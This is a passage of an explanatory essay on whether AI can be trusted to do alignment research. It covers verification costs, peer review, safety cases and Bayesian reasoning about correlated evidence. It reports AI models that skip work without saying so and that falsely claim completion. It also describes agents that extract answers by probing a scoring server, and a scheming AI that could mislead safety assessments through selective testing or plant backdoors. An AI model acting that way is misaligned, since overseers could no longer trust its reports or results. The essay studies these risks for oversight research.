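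(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

If it detects only 30% of accidental hidden goals, the probability falls only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%.

Two experts could agree about every measurement and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 12, because they disagree about how closely models deliberately trained to have hidden goals resemble the real one. Researchers can narrow the disagreement by creating hidden goals in many different ways. If the test does badly on a new kind, they learn not to rely on it. Even if it does well on all of them, they still have to judge whether an accidental hidden goal would resemble any of the ones they made.

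Because of judgements like these, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking a safety question into smaller parts is enough. Breaking it up still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do in alignment.

### How mistakes get past reviewers

Judging whether an experiment is relevant can be a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI will make mistakes on such tasks even if it is not scheming, and that human reviewers may miss more of these mistakes than they would in another person's work.

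One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of an AI's arguments are sound, 30% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. Reviewers approve every sound argument, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. Each round of training then makes the AI produce the three types in the same proportions as among the approved arguments.

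| Round | Arguments with an obvious error | Arguments with a subtle error | Arguments reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 10% | 2% |

The AI has improved, and 90% of its arguments are now sound. But subtle errors are as common as at the start, and reviewers who now reject only 2% of the work may conclude that nearly all of it is correct. The outcome is worse if reviewers prefer persuasive mistakes to careful arguments that admit doubt. If they approved only 70% of the sound arguments, each round would raise the ratio of subtle errors to sound arguments.

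AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Human reviewers know from experience where colleagues tend to go wrong, but that experience is a poor guide to a system that works differently. Bowkis and colleagues note that language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very small clues. A research agent writing a test scenario could therefore reveal that it is a test through word choices that no human reviewer would think to check.

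Later AI systems might use arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they rely on new concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Most readers can't follow a long formal proof either, but a proof checker can verify it. There is no comparable checker for an argument that a threat is unlikely.

AI systems can produce far more research than people can. Even if each paper were as reliable as a human one, the total number of mistakes would rise, and hurried reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. A mistake can also spread. If an agent designs a flawed measure of alignment and other agents work to improve their scores on it, the flaw affects all of their results.

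These are reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how large it is. To do that, researchers would need conceptual questions with known answers, and would have to compare how many human and AI errors survive the same review. The paper proposes related experiments, including one in which an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to help find them.

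### Work that looks finished

There is some evidence that AI systems make work look better than it is. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He had asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models to learn "A is B" without inferring that B is A, and to run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. Models typically skipped the harder parts, where a failure would also have been more difficult to spot.

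When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all his instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. That question is useful when the work can be compared with a list of instructions, but less so when the task is to find every serious objection to a plan, because nobody has a full list of the objections. Greenblatt also found that the models barely seemed to try on writing and conceptual tasks that are very hard to check.

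His account covers one person's use of two models, often on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he says it is not always clear whether a failure came from misalignment or a lack of skill. He had not seen the models tell clear, deliberate lies. Developers' reports, known as system cards, contain more systematic evidence, including the figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks. Any claim to have completed one of those tasks had to be false, but there is no similar way to count false claims that an argument is complete.

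On tasks like the ones he uses AI for, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, argued in a reply to Greenblatt that reducing overselling could make the remaining errors more dangerous. People notice overselling because it also happens on easy tasks. If developers eliminate it, but their systems try hard and still can't solve difficult alignment problems, the systems may produce solutions that look right both to people and to themselves. People would then no longer have overselling as a warning.

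### Philosophy and the problem of hands

Dai worries more broadly that people do not know how to check philosophy. His essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with drawing hands, which AI image generators in early 2024 often gave four or six fingers. He expected developers to fix the hands eventually because anyone can see when a hand is wrong, people understand how hands work, and they can take as many new photographs of them as they need.

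In philosophy, by contrast, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit account of what makes reasoning correct, and progress is hard to recognise. In a comment below the essay, Dai adds that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy at the time. If AI systems seemed to get much better at it but improved less than they appeared to, many more people would trust them, and those people could be hard to dissuade.

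In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to an endless debate in which people answer each argument with a counterargument while also trying to judge the proposed solutions. An argument that has survived every objection so far may fail against the next one. Such a debate has no agreed stopping point, whereas the kernel can accept a proof once it has checked the last line.

If an AI states the premises of a conceptual argument, people can often still check whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, an AI might argue that a model will not scheme because scheming requires long-term goals and the model has none. The conclusion follows, so any disagreement must be about the premises. Experiments could give some evidence about the model's goals, but whether scheming requires long-term goals depends partly on what counts as scheming.

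### What experts agree on

Carlsmith points out that philosophers often agree about the quality of work while disagreeing about its conclusion. They can recognise a new argument or a strong objection, as they did with Gettier's. People could therefore train an AI to produce work that experts rate highly, and then have it produce much more of it. He still thinks the amount of disagreement is a reason for pessimism.

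In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to write it. For example, a reader can tell that a great philosopher is better than they are.

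The scheme might produce AI systems that argue very well for opposite conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, concedes that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. An alignment team needs to know whether a threat is real, and it cannot learn this from two excellent papers that reach opposite conclusions. In a podcast episode from Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, one participant doubts that AI systems can evaluate themselves as well as the scheme requires.

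The choice of experts also matters. A reader of Dai's essay wrote that analytic philosophers, who emphasise logic and precise argument, and phenomenologists, who begin from lived experience, may each deny that the other group's work is philosophy at all. An AI trained to please one group would look incompetent to the other. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing research is any good, though they are not split into century-old traditions as philosophers are.

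### Learning from questions that have answers

Another proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, avoids asking experts to grade the hardest work. Developers would build several AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuition and another to simplicity. Developers would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, where the answers can be checked, then ask the best performer their philosophical questions.

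The proposal assumes that a way of reasoning that works on checkable questions also works on questions that can't be checked. Suppose two systems each answer 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but one trusts moral intuitions and the other ignores them. If none of the questions depend on moral intuitions, the scores give no reason to prefer either system. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

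Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. AI systems have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how AI systems will perform on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

Carlsmith would first have AI run experiments on which ways of checking conceptual work are reliable. For example, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who can't spot the mistakes, and see which kinds of AI help enable those people to spot them. They could also train an AI only on data from before a certain date and ask it about later events. Or they could build a simulated society, have an AI predict its future or the effects of a new policy, and then run the simulation to check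 the predictions.

These experiments turn part of a conceptual question into one with a known answer. If a checking method misses planted mistakes, people have good reason not to rely on it for real ones. If it finds them, people know that it catches the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant, which would not include a mistake the whole field is making, since nobody could plant that on purpose.

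## The cost of checking compared with the cost of producing

Even when people can check AI research, the time checking takes limits how much of the research they can use. Suppose a result takes 100 hours to produce and 10 hours to check. If AI does all the production and people do all the checking, each result takes people 10 hours instead of 110, so they can get through 11 times as many. They could get through 101 times as many if checking took 1 hour, but only twice as many if it took 100. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which would multiply its output by about 100 or 1,000. With human checkers, that is possible only if checking makes up no more than about 1% or 0.1% of the work.

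### Is research easier to evaluate than to do?

Leike thinks checking work is easier than producing it. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he notes that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His main evidence about research comes from the NeurIPS conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. If writing took no human time, the same number of hours could therefore yield about 84 times as many reviewed papers. Despite the short review time, two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

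Chance could account for part of the agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they miss the same errors. So 12 hours of reviewing gives some information about a paper's quality, but not enough to rely on the paper's result when a mistake would be dangerous.

Leike also argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research, even a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find its own solution. That is true, but people who accept a colleague's argument usually assume that the colleague isn't trying to fool them.

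Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, also expects people to be able to delegate alignment work to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to how easy each thinks verification is. Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them, and he expects delegated alignment work to go wrong in the same way. One reader had the opposite experience, finding that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they hadn't known about.

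Wentworth makes a more formal argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are very hard to solve. But NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check, so we can't use it to judge how common easily checked problems are.

His counterexample is writing a program that halts. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even a short program can be hard to check. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false, so checking whether it halts means settling the conjecture.

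### Rejecting what nobody can check

Several readers replied that someone who asks for a program that halts does not have to accept the Goldbach program. The person can ask for a simpler program, or for a proof that it halts, and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

Lecture slides from Stanford University define a verifier as a procedure that receives an input and a certificate, always finishes, and accepts only if the certificate shows that the input has the required property. If the property is that a program halts, the certificate can be a number of steps. For example, if a producer supplies a program and the number 1,000, the verifier runs the program for 1,000 steps and accepts if it has stopped. Otherwise, the verifier rejects the pair, but the program might still halt later.

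No such certificate exists for programs that run forever. If one did, it would be possible to determine whether any program halts by trying both kinds of certificate in turn until one worked, but no method can do this for every program. Claims that software has no security flaws are similarly hard to certify, though it may be possible to prove them for a particular program, especially if its author designed it to be proved secure.

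A formal result also supports Leike's position. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves within a general model that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone supplies. But it also proves a version of Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result, for both tasks, so even checking has no fully general solution.

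Rejecting every result that people can't check wastes good work. Suppose an AI produces 100 results, of which 60 are correct, and people can check only 20 of the correct ones. They accept those 20 and discard the other 40 correct results along with the 40 wrong ones. Leike accepts this loss, and writes that people should discard anything they can't rigorously evaluate. The loss is greater if the discarded results include the most important ones, such as a correct warning about the next model. A company may also be reluctant to discard unchecked results if its competitors use theirs.

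The policy also depends on reviewers knowing when they have failed to understand something. Wentworth objected that an adversary would look for work that seems clear but is wrong. A commenter answered that people can usually recognise a hidden flaw once someone points it out. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could quickly understand the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

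Even if the commenter is right, somebody has to find the flaw first, which is often the hard part. Leike gives an example in which a malicious AI plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will probably approve the code. Leike adds that if code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

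### How the costs vary within alignment research

Both sides can therefore be right about different kinds of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas where researchers can now measure progress, including weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not judge well unaided). He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 trying to extend scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress.

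The costs in this table are rough estimates, not measurements. They combine human and computing time.

| Type of work | What the producer supplies | Cheapest reliable check | Estimated cost relative to production | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | A theorem with a formal proof | Run the kernel and read the formal statement | 1–5% | Whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real systems |
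| Training methods scored by benchmarks | A method and a trained model | Retrain several times and score the models on new tests | 2–10% | Whether the tests measure the intended behaviour |
| Interpretability | An explanation of what part of a model does | Alter that part and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | 10–30% | Whether the explanation leaves out anything important |
| Evaluations and red teaming | A failure, or a report that a search found none | Replay the failure, or repeat the search on models with planted failures | Under 1% for a failure; 100% or more for a clean report | Whether the search covered the situations that matter |
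| Oversight protocols | A procedure that helps people judge difficult work | Plant flaws and count how many the judges find | 50–100% | Whether real flaws resemble the planted ones |
| Safety assessments | A judgement that a system is safe enough to use | None; a second team can assess the evidence separately | 50–100% for the second team | How the evidence fits together and what is missing |
| Conceptual work | A definition, an argument or a list of threats | None; people can look for counterexamples | From under 1% to far more than 100% | Whether the claim is right |

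If checking research takes 2% as much effort as producing it, people can use up to 51 times as much research, but if checking takes half as much effort, they can use only three times as much.

The estimate for training methods comes from the weak-to-strong experiment, in which the agents worked for 800 hours and a single training run took less than two hours. Ten new runs of a method that trains one model would therefore take under 20 hours, which is less than 2.5% of the agents' time. Building new tests would take additional time.

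As an example from interpretability, Leike described to Filan a neuron that seemed to respond to text about Canada. To check this, researchers can write new passages about Canada and similar passages about other things, and see whether the neuron responds only to the ones about Canada. They can also edit Canada out of a passage and see whether the neuron stops responding. Each test takes little work, but checking a claim about a whole model may require thousands of them.

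Checking an oversight protocol takes a lot of work because it requires an experiment on people. Researchers take a good answer, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show one of the two at random to judges, who evaluate it with or without an AI's help. The researchers only need to know that the altered version is worse, not what the perfect answer would be. In an experiment that Leike cites, people with an AI critic found 50% more flaws than people without one.

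### What formalisation costs

The low estimate for formal theory assumes the producer has already supplied a formal proof. In the 2000s Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist who studies proof assistants, estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took about a working week. At 40 hours a page, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The real figure would probably be higher, because research papers skip more steps than textbooks.

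GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours, about a fifth of the 88 hours that the agents took to find the proof. These are elapsed times, and many copies of a model can work at once, so we can't conclude that the AI did 6,640 hours of human work in 17. The Lean version also differs from the paper in places. Still, formalisation is now quick enough that people can require it before they read a theorem at all, and the producer has to do the work.

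The time people still have to spend on the comparison depends on the number and complexity of the formal statements, not the length of the proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, it might take an expert an afternoon. Reading the 45,000 declarations in Meta's translated textbooks at ten minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work.

### Methods that people can still follow

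Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that training methods take less time to check than to produce. They spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to propose the methods themselves, but they do not report the number of hours.

The agents built their methods from familiar parts, which made checking easier. Even a method that the researchers describe as alien is fairly simple. It looks at which training examples the student model already treats as similar, favours those whose labels match their neighbours' labels, and trains on the best-scoring half. The length and complexity of the agents' code rose at first, then levelled off while the scores continued to improve.

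Understanding a method is only part of checking its result. Some agents extracted correct answers to the questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction, resubmitting to the scoring server and seeing whether the score went up. Someone who read only a description of the training method could have understood it perfectly and still believed a false score, because the evidence of cheating was in the submission records.

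Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for ideas that humans would not have considered. They expect some of these to become hard to verify if developers reward agents only for results. A method might pass every test for reasons that nobody understands. People could still retrain models and measure the scores as easily as before, but they would have little idea when the method might stop working. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible. This could help, but if human readers decide what counts as legible, agents may learn to write explanations that are easy to follow and leave out the difficult part.

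### When output outruns the reviewers

Software companies already have more AI output than people can comfortably review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had nearly met the goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing a larger share of the changes than people were. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

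The code did not become noticeably worse. Engineers reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or people had previously reviewed more than they needed to. But these measures count only the faults that someone notices. Customers complain when a feature breaks, but a flawed experiment on deception may go unnoticed until a company relies on it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a common fault of this kind, where an experiment's code runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm.

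Automated review may not relieve the pressure on people, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

AI companies face the same problem in their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. It also points out that Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work when a person supervises the work and approves the output, whether or not they understand it.

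Suppose a team of agents produces 150 alignment results a week and each takes four hours to check. Checking them all takes 600 hours a week, which would occupy 15 full-time reviewers. If output grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have 24 minutes for each result.

The number of reviewers might even fall. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which the effort of writing a paper helps screen out weak work. When AI removes much of that effort, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily. Past a certain point in the model, reviewer capacity and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing or decline, even if editors make the best possible decisions. A company can avoid part of this problem by paying its reviewers, but it still needs people with enough expertise. Carlsmith worries that AI could greatly accelerate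 capabilities research while safety work still has to wait for slow, scarce humans.

An obvious way to save time is to check a random sample. If a reviewer checks 15 of the 150 results and each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance of finding no flaws is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%,

even if the reviewer never misses one. A reviewer who notices only 70% of flaws will find none 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a perfect reviewer would have to check 59 results, which takes about six people. The other 91 would still contain four or five flaws on average.

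Sampling is much better for estimating how often the agents make mistakes than for catching a particular mistake. A perfect reviewer who checked 15 results a week for ten weeks would find about seven or eight flaws in those 150 results, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. That may be all a company needs if each mistake does little harm. But if a scheming AI hides one dangerous flaw among 150 results, a random sample of 15 will miss it 90% of the time.

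Bodkin and colleagues propose using samples to test people's understanding as well. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and question the team responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. Researchers who might have to answer such questions have a reason to read what they approve. But a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

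Another option is to filter out flawed results before an expert sees them, as *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes for mathematics. The time this saves depends on how many results are flawed. Suppose an automatic filter removes half of all flawed results and no sound ones. If 80% of the 150 results are flawed, it removes 60 and saves 240 hours of expert time. If only 5% are flawed, it removes about four and saves 15 hours, so experts still have to read almost all of the results.

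Reviewers can also concentrate on the results that matter most. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) recommends directing scarce human attention to research that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. If only ten of the 150 results affect a decision to release a model, one person can check all ten in a week. But those ten may depend on some of the other 140. For example, a test of a new model may use a lie detector that another agent built a month earlier. If the detector is unreliable and nobody checked it, a careful review of the test may not reveal the problem.

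## From verified results to a judgement that a system is safe

Even if reviewers checked every result and found no mistakes, a company would still have to decide whether the results together show that a new model is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement an overall safety assessment. It estimates, from all the evidence, the probability that the model is not scheming. It could be a formal report, a collection of experiments or one expert's opinion. If the model will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people can evaluate that research well enough to judge the next model.

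The estimate has to be calibrated as well as favourable, meaning that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming will scheme. A company can't confirm calibration from its own record. If it assesses ten models and the true chance is 5% for each, there is a 60% chance that none will scheme, so a clean record does little to distinguish 5% from 1%.

### Misleading people with true statements

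Suppose an AI assesses a new model that behaves well in conversation but sometimes deletes the records of its actions during long coding jobs. The AI runs 5,000 tests, all of them conversations, and reports every result truthfully. Anyone who repeats the tests will get the same results. The assessment is misleading only because the AI chose to test nothing but conversations. A scheming AI might do this to mislead people, but an honest one might do it because conversations are quicker to test.

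A full record of runs that the AI can't edit would expose any results it left out of its report. But the record won't help if the AI never ran the coding jobs.

An AI can also mislead people by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a training method has no effect on deception, and the AI compares the trained model with the original after every 100 questions, up to 1,000. It stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is about 19%, because the AI has up to ten chances to find one. The full record contains every question the AI asked, but readers can't tell from it that the AI would have continued if the difference hadn't been significant.

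Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of questions in advance. But they can't plan a search for dangerous behaviour as strictly, because a good searcher follows up whatever looks suspicious. An AI that wanted a clean report could choose to follow up the leads it expected to come to nothing.

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to judge whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time never has to consider the breadth of the whole body of research.

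### What human guidance added

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers tested one kind of human steering. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from ideas written by experienced researchers with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. The guided agents had to try the human idea faithfully first, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Across seven alignment failures, the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

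This finding covers only how to solve a given problem, because people had already chosen the failures, benchmarks and models for both groups. Both groups also read a survey of the literature, so even the unguided agents had plenty of human ideas to work from.

Chen and colleagues chose problems by rules that were sensible for an experiment but would leave gaps in a safety assessment. They picked failures that were already widely studied, and used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it. A model that scored lower might lack the ability to do better, and one that scored higher had little room to improve. These rules exclude any failure that small models rarely show, even if a more capable model would show it often.

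When the agents could choose their own methods, they mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Agents that chose their own problems might also favour those people already write about, though the study didn't test this.

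No one can tell from a score which problems were never attempted. Suppose a model could cause a disaster in 12 independent ways, each with a 5% chance. Agents work on ten of them and reduce each chance to 1%. Their results are all correct, and the total risk calculated from them is 9.6%. Including the other two raises it to 18.4%. Even if the agents eliminated all ten dangers, the risk would still be almost 10%, and further progress on their benchmarks could not reduce it.

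Some of the missing problems have no benchmark, and others may be too slow to study in this way. 150 attempts took 75 hours of computing, at half an hour of training each. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, 150 would take 450 days on the same machine. Like Griffin, they worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

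### Ten correct papers and one shared assumption

Even if the agents studied the right questions, people could still combine the answers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same unproven theory. Their example of such a theory is the persona selection model, which says roughly that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training picks out one of them, the assistant.

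To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose each paper reports a test that says "safe" 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. Before reading the papers, people think the two possibilities equally likely. All ten tests say "safe". If the tests are independent, the probability that the model is scheming is

0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case every test says "safe" 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. A scheming model could then get ten "safe" results by beating ten working tests, which is extremely unlikely, or because the theory is false. The probability that it is scheming becomes

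(0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 9%.

This is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, yet none of the papers contains an error. Each could even state that there is a 10% chance its theory is wrong. A careful reader might allow for this in each paper separately, by raising the chance that a scheming model passes from 30% to 36% (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9). Treating the papers as independent would then give a 0.01% chance of scheming, which is still almost 900 times too low, because the reader has treated one doubt about a shared theory as ten separate doubts that would all have to be justified at once.

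More papers of the same kind would hardly lower the chance of scheming. Five would leave it at 9.4%, and ten or even a hundred would leave it at 9.1%.

The answer also depends on how the tests fail. If a false theory makes them return "safe" every time instead of 90% of the time, the chance of scheming after ten "safe" results is about 19%. Ten working tests would all pass a safe model only 35% of the time, so a perfect set of results suggests that the tests may pass every model. It raises the probability that the theory is false from 10% to 39%.

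Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. Agents with the same weights, training data or reward system may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases. Researchers in a field, both human and AI, tend to share methods and concepts. The agents in the August study are an example. If almost every method for reducing sycophancy comes from one idea, a hundred successes provide fewer than a hundred independent reasons to trust that idea.

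Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others don't show up even if someone compares every pair of papers. Suppose three tests are each wrong half the time, with four equally likely outcomes in which either all three are wrong, or only the first, only the second or only the third is. Any two of them are both wrong 25% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if they were independent.

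The links can also change suddenly. Many papers may reasonably assume that a model can't influence how training changes it. If the next model learns to do this, their conclusions could all fail at once, even though they were sound for every earlier model.

### Problems that leaders can see

Company leaders and governments decide whether to release a model, and they are more likely to delay a release over a problem they understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't allow an AI's release while it seemed unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well allow the release even though the problem is unsolved. Dai acknowledges that real problems fall on a spectrum between the two.

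His legible examples include AI systems that help terrorists on request or say they want humans to go extinct. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because, as he points out, most readers will misunderstand an example or dismiss it. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists candidates anyway. One is that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

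Dai worries that solving the legible problems removes the main reason to delay a release. Suppose leaders will release a powerful model as soon as the legible problems look solved. People alone would need six years to solve those and five to solve the illegible ones, so both would be solved by the release. If AI agents solve the legible problems in two years but don't speed up the other work, the model is released three years before the illegible problems are solved. If the agents triple the speed of both kinds of work, the illegible problems are solved in 20 months, before the release.

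The worry therefore depends on agents helping much more with legible problems than with illegible ones. This is plausible for agents that need a score to improve on, since people are more likely to build a benchmark for a danger they understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may make one more likely. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

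Several readers doubted that leaders would delay a release even to fix legible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would release a model regardless, fixing its legible problems makes it safer without making the release happen sooner. Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay a release.

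Another reader thought much useful work falls outside even that version. For example, Anthropic would probably not delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was poor, so improving the document would reduce the danger without making the release any earlier. The same reader argued that problems are easiest to solve once they become legible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments and test solutions. Dai considers a related argument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people may need to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve less legible ones. For instance, aligning today's models could teach them skills they need to align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

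A reader who largely agreed with Dai worried less about timing than about the solutions themselves, which often make illegible problems worse. The reader's main example was training models on human approval, which can remove faults that people notice while rewarding the model for hiding the rest.

Moving effort to illegible problems also raises a practical difficulty. One commenter asked how anyone could tell which of the people working on them were making progress and which were wasting their time. The same question applies to AI systems. A company that assigned half its agents to illegible problems would receive a lot of research that it had no good way to check.

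For this reason, Dai's argument is more convincing as a case for telling leaders what remains unsolved than for neglecting problems that agents can measurably reduce. In the comments, he agrees that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions on legible problems alone. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, he also hopes that future AI advisers might understand the problems that people overlook, but that would again require AI systems that are good at philosophy.

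### Putting the gaps into the assessment

People can limit an AI's control over which questions the research addresses by listing the required questions before it begins. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), engineers of safety-critical systems commonly list the hazards and the ways each could lead to harm, then argue that the measures against each hazard are sufficient. If nobody has tested a new model on long coding jobs, the entry for those jobs stays blank, and anyone deciding whether to release the model can see the gap. The AI could be allowed to suggest new entries but not to remove any.

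The list can include only hazards that someone has thought of. A company in a hurry may also fill a blank with a weak study, so the people who write the list should state in advance what counts as an adequate one, such as how many coding jobs it must include, how long the jobs must be, and what opportunities to misbehave they must offer.

A safety case also sets out how the answers support the conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that AI developers should base their safety cases on established safety assurance methods, and it sketches how this might work for two dangers, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction.

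Safety cases for AI commonly use three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a disaster even if it tried, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that it wouldn't try. Some researchers leave out the alignment argument and assume that the model is misaligned, which avoids the hardest judgement. This works only while the model is weak enough, or the safeguards strong enough, for one of the other arguments to succeed.

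Writing the argument down can expose an assumption that two parts of it share. Suppose a company thinks its inability argument and its control argument each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. But both may depend on the model having done its best in tests. If it held back, it may be more capable than the company thinks, and the safeguards have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. If there is a 5% chance that the model held back and that both arguments fail as a result, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%, even though each still has only a 10% chance of being wrong.

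A Bayesian network extends this kind of calculation to a larger set of evidence. It is a diagram in which each uncertain statement has a node, arrows show which statements affect which others, and every node has a table of probabilities. The ten-paper example needs one node for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the theory is true, and ten for the test results. Bowkis and colleagues note that safety-case specialists have already proposed using such networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

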